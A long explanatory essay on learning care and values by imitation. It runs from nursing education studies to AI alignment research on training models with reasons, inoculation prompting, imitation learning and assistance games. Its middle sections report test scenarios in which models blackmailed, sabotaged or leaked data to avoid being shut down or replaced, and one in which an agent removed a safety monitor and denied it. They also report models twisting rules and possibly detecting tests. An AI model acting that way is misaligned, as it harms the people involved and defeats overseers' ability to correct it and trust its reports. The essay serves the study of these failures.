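The scores of both groups in Johnson's study rose by about ten more points after the discussion, which lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Some researchers think nearly all the learning happens at this stage. In *Debriefing*, Shinnick, Woo and colleagues (2011) tested 162 nursing students on heart failure. Scores fell by 5.6 points out of 100 after the practical part and rose by 6.8 after the discussion, and the researchers concluded that students gained knowledge only from the discussion.

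Their own control group casts doubt on this. These students spent the time chatting in a room and took the second test before the practical part, and their scores fell too. The students who had already done the practical part scored significantly higher than the control group. Scores probably fell because the second test, which used different questions, was harder.

Janicas and Narchi (2019) give a fairer estimate in *Evaluation of nursing students' learning using realistic scenarios with and without debriefing*. They taught 120 students in São Paulo to vaccinate children, then had them practise with a manikin, taking turns to play the nurse and the child's mother. Only some of the students then discussed their practice with a teacher. Nurses who didn't know which group a student was in marked each performance out of 10. Scores rose from 7.68 to 9.21 with the discussion and from 7.66 to 8.44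 without it, about half as much, although some students in the second group looked up answers to their own questions.

A teacher can also help before the simulation by telling observers what to watch for. *Observer roles that optimise learning in healthcare simulation education* (O'Regan, Molloy and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nine studies. In five of them, observers learned as much as participants or more, and four of those five gave observers a checklist or some other guide. In the two studies where participants learned more, observers had no guide. With only nine studies, this may be a coincidence, and Johnson's observers did well without a guide. But a guide could keep a student's attention on what matters, as leaving out the dashboard light did for the driving clone, though she would then no longer be learning from demonstrations alone.

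Participants also learn from the people who watched them. In *Empowering future nurses*, a first-year student says it helped to hear about things she had not been fully aware of, "because you don't see yourself in a way".

### Experts who voice their reasoning

In 1989 the education researchers Allan Collins (no relation to the sociologist's theory of tacit knowledge), John Seely Brown and Susan Newman proposed a way of teaching that they called cognitive apprenticeship. An apprentice tailor can see the master cut the cloth, but a pupil can't see an expert reader think. The expert therefore has to make her thinking audible. With the woman and her cardigan, it might go like this:

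1. The therapist helps the woman while a student watches, and voices her reasoning. She is waiting because the hand is nearly in, and would step in if the shoulder began to hurt.
2. The student tries it with the therapist beside her, giving hints.
3. The therapist takes on the hardest part, perhaps supporting the arm while the student decides when to help. She does less as the student improves.
4. The student explains her own decisions and compares them with what the therapist would have done.
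5. The student works alone with someone new.

Camille Leadingham, at Ohio University, used the approach to teach nursing students how to assess a patient's health. Experts thought aloud, and students debated their reasoning.

Only the first step involves a demonstration, and even then the therapist comments on what she does. Her commentary may be wrong, as rheumatologists' descriptions of their own prescribing were. But the student can check what she says against what she does, and the later steps show whether the student has understood.

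Some evidence suggests that seeing an expert helps even before coaching starts. *Clinical Judgment and Transfer of Learning from Simulation* describes a study of 275 students at five nursing schools, in which those who saw an expert nurse at work before caring for a simulated older patient showed significantly better clinical judgement than those who had not. In *Effectiveness of a role-modeling intervention on student nurse simulation competency* (2013), students' average score in a heart failure simulation rose from 59 to 87 after they saw a role model, though having attempted a simulation before may also have helped. Students who waited longer before the second attempt scored lower.

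### Learning bad habits

Students on real wards can't choose to watch only experts. In 1960, the psychoanalyst Isabel Menzies described how nurses at a London teaching hospital spoke of patients by bed number or diseased organ, as in "the liver in bed 10". Students learned this detachment along with the hospital's routines, which she argued protected nurses from the distress of getting close to people who might die.

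Kath Melia interviewed 40 student nurses in Scotland for *Learning and Working* (1987). The students had found that they fit in by working fast and looking busy, and that ward staff didn't count talking to patients as work. A learner that watched the nurse with 30 minutes, without knowing about her time limit, would reach a similar conclusion. But Melia's students still distinguished the nursing they learned in college from the nursing that wards expected, and they adapted to wherever they were rather than simply coming to believe what the wards taught them.

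Feudtner, Christakis and Christakis surveyed 665 medical students in Pennsylvania for *Do clinical clerks suffer ethical erosion?* (1994). Almost all had heard doctors speak disparagingly of patients, and 62% thought they had lost at least some of their own ethical principles. Yet 67% had felt bad or guilty about something they had done. The survey relied on students' own accounts, but the guilt suggests that many still held standards that their seniors' behaviour had not replaced.

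A student needs a standard of good care to reject a bad example. She may have learned it in college, from a better nurse on another ward, or from the time a nurse was brusque with her grandmother. A machine trained only on recordings from one ward where every nurse calls a patient "the liver in bed 10" would have no basis for treating that as wrong.

### Copying what doesn't matter

Some of what an expert does is neither good nor bad. Before helping a patient wash, a nurse might clean her hands, draw the curtain even though the other beds are empty, and click her pen twice. A recording shows all three equally clearly, but cleaning her hands prevents infection, drawing the curtain is a custom that shows respect, and clicking the pen is a quirk.

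Children often copy actions that serve no purpose, which psychologists call over-imitation. In a 2005 experiment, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed young children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was transparent and the poking was visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it but the children kept doing it.

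*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) draws on research suggesting that children copy needless actions partly because they take them for norms, the shared rules about how people do things. Children are also selective. The paper cites an experiment by Keupp and colleagues (2016) in which preschoolers copied fewer useless actions when copying had a downside. Copying first and asking later may be a sensible policy for a child who has to join a community full of unexplained customs.

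Wynn and colleagues tested whether language models are equally selective. Their newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B, had to answer difficult exam questions. It did better with help from two other agents, both running on GPT-5 nano, but they enforced a hidden rule, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing the made-up word "drendal" instead of "and". The agents shared their reasoning if the newcomer's message followed the rule, and otherwise replied "No response." without explanation. Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watched at first and gradually took part more.

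A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten debates largely failed to learn the rules, even when the researchers used the much stronger Claude Sonnet. They then added a separate component that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the community, and tested four designs of it with three models. Gemma 4 31B followed the rules about 69% of the time, and the other two models about 35%. Adding a symbol was fairly easy, but using a word an exact number of times was hard.

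Next, the researchers gave individual members quirks that nobody enforced. The better a system followed the real rule, the more quirks it copied. One system worked out that messages needed a lightning bolt, but also treated a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish" as required. Designs that took into account which messages the community had rejected copied somewhat fewer quirks.

Finally, Wynn and colleagues made copying use up limited space. They limited messages to 200 words, told the system about the limit, and gave members wordy quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B, both correct answers and rule-following fell by more than half, whereas a selective learner would have dropped the sonnet and kept the rule. The researchers infer that the models kept copying indiscriminately and ran out of room for the answer and the rule.

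The instructions may explain part of the copying. In the simplest design, the researchers told the model to make each message "consistent with the communication patterns" it had seen, so copying quirks followed the instructions. The failures are more informative in the design that asked for the simplest rule separating accepted messages from rejected ones. No people attempted the task, so the contrast with children relies on quite different experiments. The three models that ran the components were also much weaker than the strongest available in 2026.

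The invented rules limit what the results imply for care. Wynn and colleagues made them arbitrary so that no model could have learned them in training. But this also made the rules as pointless as the quirks, so a model could not tell them apart by their purpose. A model trained on text about infection has a good reason to copy the hand-washing and ignore the pen. It would be less able to judge whether to copy unwritten customs specific to one ward, such as leaving a door ajar when the patient inside is dying.

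### What human learners bring

Johnson's observers had nearly finished a nursing degree, so they already knew enough to learn a lot from a few minutes of television. In *Prerequisites for entry to advanced nurse practitioner studies*, Aanderud-Larsen, Østlien and Leonardsen (2024) interviewed 12 Norwegian nurses who were training in anaesthesia after several years on other wards. One explained that when a patient feels sick, an experienced nurse thinks of falling blood pressure before she thinks of an anti-sickness drug. A language model has this kind of knowledge from text, so it resembles Johnson's students more than a robot that starts with only recordings does. But another of the nurses said that people learn to recognise the very ill only by seeing enough of them, and reading is a poor substitute for that.

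Human learners also have a body like the patient's. A student who sees someone lifted by the armpits can imagine the strain in her own shoulders. A model's training text may include the fact that lifting people this way hurts them, but it won't include how much force this particular patient's shoulder can take.

Every student has also received care, as a baby and usually as a patient. A model trained on text may have some advantage here, since it has read more patients' accounts of their treatment than any nurse could hear in a lifetime. Those accounts could give it a standard for rejecting the habit of calling a patient "the liver in bed 10". However, its training text also contains plenty of contempt for patients, and people with advanced dementia appear in it mostly through the words of others.

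Text offers less help with questions and correction. A model can learn from the many questions other people ask in text and the many mistakes teachers correct there. But text contains no corrections of the model's own attempts, and such corrections proved very useful for robots. A language model with only the recording also can't ask the therapist why she stood still for forty seconds, as a student could on the way to the next patient.

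## Do language models learn values better when they are also taught the reasons?

Developers can add the reasons that a recording leaves out to a language model's training data. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in its fellowship programme published two sets of experiments on whether this helps. Both compared training on examples of good conduct with training that also explained the conduct. The experiments tested software agents that had a chance to do something seriously wrong in an office, and did not involve nurses or patients.

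### Ten thousand refusals

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one, a model that handles a company's email learns that a man called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models blackmailed him. One called blackmail "an ethical gray area" in its written reasoning but chose it anyway because the stakes were high.

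In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic tried to fix this. They blame a gap in the training. Claude 4 had learned good conduct almost entirely from ordinary chats, but in the dilemmas it was using tools with nobody talking to it. They think it relied instead on what it had learned from text in general, including science fiction in which AI turns on people. Misconduct was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

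Their first remedy was close to plain behavioural cloning. They had Claude write scenarios like the test, in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical shortcut to it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the shortcut, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Although the training examples were much like the test, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime).

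The team then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote the answers, for instance to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only the transcripts in which the assistant resisted. The assistant made the same decision in both sets, but discussed the ethics much more in the new one. In one of the original transcripts, an AI that inspects damaged boats takes a sentence or two to dismiss the idea of sabotaging a rival system. In one of the new transcripts, an AI facing an unfair performance test works out that changing the figures would be falsifying records, and decides to raise the unfairness through proper channels.

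Training on the new answers cut misconduct to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and found a similar pattern, so the amount of data doesn't explain it.

### Advice to other people

The most efficient training set contained no scenarios like those in the test. Instead, it showed Claude advising users who faced dilemmas. In one example, the user defends a power grid against hackers. A rule requires human approval for any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks what the limit should be. Claude declines to name a number, because the decision belongs to people who know the grid and are accountable for it. It asks what caused the accident that led to the rule, when an automated defence cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests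 letting software act alone only where the effects are small and easy to reverse.

Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and the model trained on the advice did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models did in situations far from its training.

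The researchers made the advice in six steps:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should think and behave, into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the user's message.
4. Have Claude review the message and improve it.
5. Generate an answer, with an instruction that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
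6. Show Claude the whole exchange and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the answer to fit that section better.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Right conduct, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Right conduct with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| Right conduct with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | About 1% |
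| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users, without step 4 | 2% |
| Advice to users, without step 6 | 19% |

Leaving out the final rewrite removed nearly all the benefit, so the benefit depended heavily on the quality of the answers, not just on the topic of ethical advice.

These better examples are still demonstrations, and the model learned to predict them word by word, as it had the plain refusals. A learner can copy reasoning when it is written out, like the commentary of a therapist who thinks aloud for a student. The experiments suggest that a model learns more from copying someone's deliberation than from copying only the decision. They are therefore not evidence against imitation in general. However, the model is no longer learning from demonstrations alone, because the examples state reasons. Those reasons also came partly from a document that people had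 written for the purpose, and a recording of a nurse at work would include no such document.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the reasons. The extra instructions asked for honesty and respect for human decisions as well as reflection, so the new answers may have shown better conduct as well as giving reasons. The AI with the unfair test explained why it wouldn't cheat and also took its complaint to the people in charge. The final rewrite could have improved anything the constitution covers.

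### Same cheese, different values

An explanation should matter most when the examples fit several values equally well, as a carer's actions often do. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) created such a case in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They wanted to teach a model to prefer affordable things, using only chats in which an assistant expresses tastes such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone who likes affordable things might have those tastes, but so might someone who likes American things or someone who just likes cream cheese.

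The researchers first trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different documents, then trained both on exactly the same chats. One copy's documents explained the cheese preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by American values. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

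Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a simple picture of why:

P(*value* | *examples*, *documents*) ∝ P(*examples* | *value*) × P(*value* | *documents*).

Suppose the documents make affordability nine times as likely as American values. If both values predict the cheese choices equally well, each example multiplies both sides of the odds by the same number, so the odds stay at nine to one however many examples the model sees.

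Models trained on both the documents and the example chats about cheese showed the intended value more strongly than models trained on the documents without the chats. The chats seem to have taught the models to act on a value that the documents had only described. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents also had to say that the preference came from the value, because mentioning the two together was not enough.

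Li and colleagues then tested the method on misconduct. Two larger Qwen models played a company's email agent, which discovers that the company may replace it. The agent could prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the end justifies the means. They also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The example chats were short, single exchanges, so nothing in them resembled the test.

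| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Examples that include reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Explanatory documents and examples | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is based on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method in which the examples include a model's step-by-step reasoning about its guidelines. Training on the documents first did better, even when the examples that followed contained no such reasoning. Using only the documents or only the examples did much worse than using both.

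The advantage may shrink as the number of examples grows. Li and colleagues varied that number from 1,250 to 80,000. Models that had trained on the documents first needed a tenth to a sixtieth as many examples to do equally well. But with the largest sets, Qwen3-32B did about as well from examples that included reasoning as it did with the documents, and its misconduct was close to zero either way. Perhaps the documents only help a model learn faster what it could also learn from enough examples that include reasoning. The test may also have been too easy for these models to reveal a difference.

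Kutasov and colleagues found that explanatory documents helped Claude. They trained models on invented blog posts, podcast transcripts and papers about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. In one experiment, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models also learned the constitution's content better from documents than from chats containing the same information. The researchers suspect that models are accustomed to learning facts from documents, whereas a chat full of unfamiliar claims may teach a model that the assistant makes things up.

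### Rules with and without reasons

Developers disagree about whether to give a model clear rules or cultivate its judgement. Li and colleagues compared three versions of a document containing the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, and the second also explained the values behind each one. The third divided the rules into many detailed subrules and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misconduct compared with the rules alone.

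The difference between subrules and explanations was clearest in how often models twisted their rules to justify harm. In The Decoder's example, a model treats its own deletion as the kind of irreversible action a rule tells it to prevent. With the bare rules, this reasoning appeared in 20% of cases for Qwen2.5-32B and 6% for Qwen3-32B. The rates fell to 12% and 2% with subrules, and to 2% and 0% with explanations.

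The same thing could happen in care. "Let her dress herself" is a sensible rule for the woman with the cardigan, but a therapist who wants a rest could use it as an excuse. That is harder to do if the rule comes with its reason, that practice will help her arm recover. All three versions in the experiment contained rules, so the results don't suggest doing without them. Concrete guidance also worked better than a general instruction to behave like an ethical human.

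### Changing what an example means

In the cheese experiment, explanations guided how a model extended a pattern. They can also stop a model from extending one. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code with hidden security flaws, and some of the models then became malicious in conversations unrelated to code. The same code no longer had this effect when the researchers changed the requests so that the user wanted flawed code for a computer security class. With that change, the model was helping the user instead of betraying them.

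*Inoculation prompting* turns this into a technique. As *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) describes it, developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, such as "Show malice in your answers," to each example in training data that may be harmful. They leave the instruction out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that models trained this way show the bad trait less in normal use. This is probably because a malicious answer is unsurprising after a request for malice, so training changes the model's general behaviour less. The instruction has to fit the behaviour, and the trait may still appear when something in a conversation triggers it.

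Kutasov and colleagues reversed this technique by putting well-behaved answers after an instruction to stop at nothing, and found that this reduced misconduct further. A good answer to a ruthless instruction can't come from obedience alone, so the model probably had to change more to produce it.

Framing can also affect which parts of an example a model learns. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models trained on tagged examples of risky advice written in a distinctive style, such as German, verse or Shakespearean English. They picked up the style outside the tagged examples, but the bad conduct spread less. A simple inoculation prompt worked better overall. A similar method might let a model learn good technique from a ward where nurses call a patient "the liver in bed 10" without also learning their contempt. But developers would have to recognise the contempt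 as a fault before they could label it.

Good examples can have unexpected effects as well. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained copies of four models on one value at a time, taken from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how this changed their conduct on 66 values. They scored the effect of training on value 1 on conduct related to value 2 as:

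*G* = (*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if *a′* ≥ *a*, and (*a′* − *a*) / *a* if *a′* < *a*.

Here *a* and *a′* are how closely the model followed value 2 before and after the training, on a scale from 0 to 1. If training for kindness raises honesty from 0.6 to 0.8, *G* is 0.5, because the training has closed half the gap between 0.6 and 1. If honesty instead falls to 0.45, *G* is −0.25.

How similar two values sounded barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing a model's internal activity as it applied each value predicted them much better, with a correlation of 0.45. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. A developer who trains a model on kind bedside conversations could therefore get one that agrees with every frightened patient, including those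 who need to be told patiently that they are not dreaming. The study did not test whether explaining when kindness requires disagreement would prevent this.

### Reciting reasons and acting on them

A model might learn to give good reasons without acting on them. Kutasov and colleagues looked for this by comparing models trained on different sets of documents about the constitution. The models that remembered its contents better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak because more training could improve all three measures without one causing another.

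Other results suggest that the models did not fully learn what they were taught. They answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think". The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can describe a character that it hasn't fully taken on. The models that had learned from the documents and stories still blackmailed in 19% of the tests.

The tests are also artificial. An AI working in a real office would rarely find evidence of an affair and a shutdown notice in the same inbox, and a model may notice this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses two problems with fixed tests: results may not carry over to real use, and models may be able to tell that they are being tested. Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided the second problem by using models whose main training had ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. Those models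 could not have read about the scenario, but they might still have guessed that it was a test.

It is also unclear how well the lessons survive later training. Li and colleagues did not test whether the effects of their method last through reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues did test this with their own documents, and the benefit lasted, but the scoring rewarded the same harmless behaviour that the documents encouraged. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if the scoring rewarded cheating. The two teams shared several researchers, so the second result is not an independent confirmation of the first.

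### OpenAI's revised guidance

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn the five values and follow the Model Spec's principles.

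OpenAI has not yet shown that these methods work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI will share results later. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) points out that the company admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

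Some of the new guidance would be familiar to an occupational therapist. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes what a model should do when a user who wants to learn a skill asks it to do the task instead. The model should briefly explain the trade-off, without lecturing, and let the user choose between handing the task over and working on it together. In another example, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a chocolate cake. Ordering it at once would ignore the earlier request, and refusing would apply that request too strictly, so the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception. The woman who hates being dressed by other people but asks for help one morning presents much the same problem.

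Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cake example is fairly easy, because asking takes a few seconds and does no harm, but a therapist whose patient is starting to fall has no time to ask. Mowshowitz also regrets that OpenAI removed passages on kindness and loving humanity when it cut its guidance on style. In Newsroom America's summary, "care" now means attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. Nurses would recognise all of that, but their definition of compassion also includes a strong motivation to help.

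### From text to bodily care

All these experiments used text, and most measured whether a model avoided obvious wrongdoing like blackmail. A carer more often has to choose between several decent actions, such as waiting, steadying an elbow or fetching a warmer cardigan, and a model that avoids obvious wrongdoing could still choose badly among them.

Even so, the OpenRoboCare recordings closely parallel the cheese experiment, because they can't show whether therapists rolled one manikin onto a bedpan because it was heavy or because it was male. A document explaining that rolling takes less effort with a heavy body would suggest that weight was the reason. A robot run by a model that had also learned from such text might then treat a slight man correctly without another recording. Explanations could be especially useful here because OpenRoboCare has only 21 examples of placing a bedpan, whereas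 Li and colleagues' smallest set had 1,250 examples.

An explanation helps only if the learner can perceive what it refers to. A nurse might explain that she called for help because the patient's skin was clammy. A system that has only the charts still couldn't identify such patients, though it would know to ask a colleague to check their skin. Explanations also can't replace practice in using force. "Support her elbow without lifting it" gives a robot a reason to press lightly, but the robot still has to find out how lightly to press on a particular patient's arm.

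The reasons experts give can also be wrong, because experts sometimes misdescribe their own practice. In the cheese experiment, the researchers made up both explanations, and each model followed the one it was given. A therapist's tidy but mistaken account of her work could therefore steer a learner as effectively as a true one. This can help where experts disagree, because a hospital could use explanations to teach the approach it has chosen, as Harries did with her students.

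A fairer test for care would train two learners on the same recordings of therapists sometimes waiting and sometimes helping, but give only one learner the therapists' reasons. Researchers could then see which learner stops waiting when the woman putting on her cardigan is shivering. They would also need a case where the recorded reason no longer applies. For example, the therapist may have waited because the woman wanted to dress herself, but she may want something else today, and the learner would have to ask her.

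## When is imitation a good way to give AI human values?

Developers who want an AI system to act on human values face much the same choice as the makers of a care robot. They can write rules, have the system maximise a reward, or have it imitate people. The problems with learning care from demonstrations are reasons to doubt imitation, but imitation has a safety advantage.

### The safety case for copying people

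A good imitator does roughly what a person would do. An AI that imitated an occupational therapist might wait too long or hold an elbow clumsily, but it would seldom do something no therapist has done. A system that maximises a reward has no such limit. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Human cleaners don't do this, so a machine that copied them wouldn't do it either.

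However, an imitator's own mistakes can take it into situations that no demonstrator ever got into, and earlier theory mostly assumed that the learner could then start again. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator for a world that never resets. It works as follows:

1. List the policies that the demonstrator might be following, and give each a starting weight.
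2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, raise the weights of the policies that predicted her action and lower the others.
3. Keep the leading policies. A policy qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every policy ranked above it, where α is a small number that the developers choose.
4. Give each action the lowest probability that any leading policy gives it.
5. Use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

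In symbols:

P(imitator does *a*) = min π(*a* | history), taken over the leading policies,

P(ask) = 1 − Σ P(imitator does *a*), summed over all the actions.

Suppose there are two leading policies. Under one, the therapist waits with probability 0.8 and helps with probability 0.2. Under the other, she does each with probability 0.5. The imitator waits with probability 0.5, helps with probability 0.2 and asks the therapist with probability 0.3. It stops asking once the leading policies agree.

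Cohen and colleagues tried this on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. She works by intuition and couldn't write down the probabilities behind her choices. A client quits once the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible versions of the agent. Each run had 32,768 steps, and some 12,000 of them would bring a request. The imitator asked the agent about 487 times per run on average, or for roughly one request in 25. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

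They also proved that the imitator asks less and less often and its choices very probably converge on the demonstrator's. Most importantly for safety, an event that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge stays unlikely with the imitator in charge. People may avoid some events for very good reasons that nobody has written down, and the imitator avoids them too without being given the reasons.

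The guarantees are loose, though. If *w* is the starting weight of the true policy and |*A*| is the number of possible actions, the bound on asking is:

E[Σ P(ask)³] ≤ |*A*| × (24/*w* + 12) / α³.

For the travel agent, the right-hand side is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the left-hand side could never exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The theorem therefore did not guarantee the small number of questions, but it is an encouraging experimental result.

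The proofs also rest on assumptions that often fail in care. The true policy must be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues accept is often unrealistic, and developers must set α well below a weight they don't know. The demonstrator must act on the same history that the imitator sees, which isn't the case when a nurse acts on the feel of clammy skin that the imitator can't touch. The result about rare events also assumes that the world responds to an action in the same way whoever chose it. That assumption fails if a patient welcomes a therapist's hand under her elbow but refuses a robot's.

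### Learning from people we admire

An imitator is only as good as the person it copies, so developers have to choose whom to copy. *Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (Zagzebski, 2010) builds a moral theory on admirably good people, whom it calls exemplars. People could talk about water long before chemists knew what it was made of, by pointing at some and meaning "stuff like that". In the same way, someone can point at a good person and mean "people like that" without being able to define goodness. The theory then defines virtue, duty and the good life by reference to exemplars.

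*Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (Zagzebski, 2013) applies a theory of moral exemplars to moral education. People identify exemplars through admiration that survives reflection, and admiration also makes them want to be like the person they admire. A child can therefore learn kindness from a kind grandmother years before the child can say what kindness is. Researchers used much the same method to find skilled Catalan nurses when they asked colleagues who they would want looking after a close relative.

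Some machine ethicists want to build AI on this theory because developers could point to good people instead of defining goodness. Stenseke has a related plan for artificial virtuous agents that would learn from the bottom up, using neural networks and a reward based on the ancient idea of living well.

Admiration is central to Zagzebski's exemplarist moral theory, but an AI that only imitates doesn't have it. Birondo (2017), in a review of *Exemplarist Moral Theory*, notes that Zagzebski also gives a central role to its opposite, contempt. A student nurse who feels contempt for a colleague's cruelty has a reason not to copy it, but a behavioural clone relies on people to judge what is admirable when they choose its training data.

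Copying a good person can also be the wrong way to learn from her. Grigoletto (2018) distinguishes between strictly emulating an exemplar and drawing inferences from her conduct, and argues that strict emulation causes problems when the exemplar is a hero or a saint. A nurse who spends her days off with dying patients may be admirable, but a hospital that expected this of everyone would struggle to keep its nurses. Behavioural cloning is closer to strict emulation. Stueber (2023), in *Our Admiration for Exemplars and the Impartial Spectator Perspective*, prefers an account based on Adam Smith, who thought people learn to judge their own conduct by imagining how an impartial spectator would see it. If Smith was right, a learner needs experience of other people's judgements as well as good examples.

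### Failings, disagreements and new situations

Even admirable people have failings, and an imitator copies them. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed keeps rare events rare, but it also reproduces common ones, such as a rushed nurse's failure to talk to her patients. Defenders of imitation can reply that hospitals already know how to look for human failings, and that developers can leave bad examples out of the training data. These measures help with failings that people recognise, but they help less with habits that a whole profession shares, because nobody would think to remove them.

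Good demonstrators also disagree. Suppose half the therapists in a clinic always wait when someone struggles with a sleeve, and half always help. If whoever is free answers the imitator's questions, the imitator will learn that "the demonstrator" waits half the time. Once confident of this, it will stop asking and choose at random, which none of the therapists would do. Recording who gave each answer would let the imitator follow one therapist consistently, but someone would have to choose which one, as Harries did.

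Language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because they learn from a very uneven sample of humanity. In AI Frontiers' *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, cites research that compared a GPT model's answers about values with those of people in many countries. The model's answers matched people's less closely in countries that were culturally further from the United States.

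AI systems will also face situations that no person has been in. Nobody has ever talked to a million people in one evening or worked alongside a thousand copies of herself. *A for Artificial, but Also Alien* argues that a strong AI would differ from people in its body, needs, perception and sense of time, so its virtues would have to differ too. A nurse's patience is partly a matter of controlling her irritation, which doesn't apply to a machine that never gets irritated. An imitator that asks for help when it is unsure would notice that the situation was new, but the person it asked might not know what to do either. People can still give advice about situations they haven't faced, and training Claude on written advice to other people improved its own conduct in tests.

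The last objection to imitation concerns how it handles complaints from the people affected. Suppose the woman with the cardigan asks a robot to stop talking her through every movement. The therapist it learned from always did this, and nobody in the recordings minded, so the robot carries on. With more varied recordings, it could learn to respond to complaints as the therapist does. But it would still give the woman's complaint only as much weight as the therapist would, so if the therapist tends to ignore complaints, the robot will too.

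### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues start from the difference between copying what someone wants and helping them get it. A robot that watches people in the morning could work out that they want coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee. They proposed treating help as a game with two players, now usually called an assistance game. Both players try to maximise the same total:

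E[Σ γᵗ × *R*(*s*, *a*_human, *a*_robot; θ)].

Here *s* is the situation at time *t*, γ discounts the future, and θ is what the human wants, which only she knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible θ and updates them as it watches her. Since its score depends on what she wants, it gains by asking questions and by paying attention when she corrects it.

The human gains by teaching, which can mean giving a demonstration that isn't her best work. In one example, a person and a robot make office supplies, and she values a staple at 0.51 points and a paperclip at 0.49. She can make two items while the robot watches, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

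| What she makes | What the robot infers | What the robot makes | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | She clearly prefers staples | 90 staples | 1.02 + 45.9 = 46.92 |
| One of each | She likes both about equally | 50 of each | 1 + 50 = 51 |

An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, but by giving up 0.02 points, she gains more than four. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map with several good places. The expert's route went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the others. A route designed for teaching visited more than one, and the robot did better afterwards. Recordings of carers at work are mostly like the expert's route, because the carers are trying to help the patient, not teach a machine.

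For years, researchers could solve such games only in tiny worlds with about ten possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the video game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. A standard trial-and-error method learned to build almost nothing because most of its early guesses lost points. The new method trains a neural network to predict the player's next actions and the likely rewards, then searches possible moves before choosing one.

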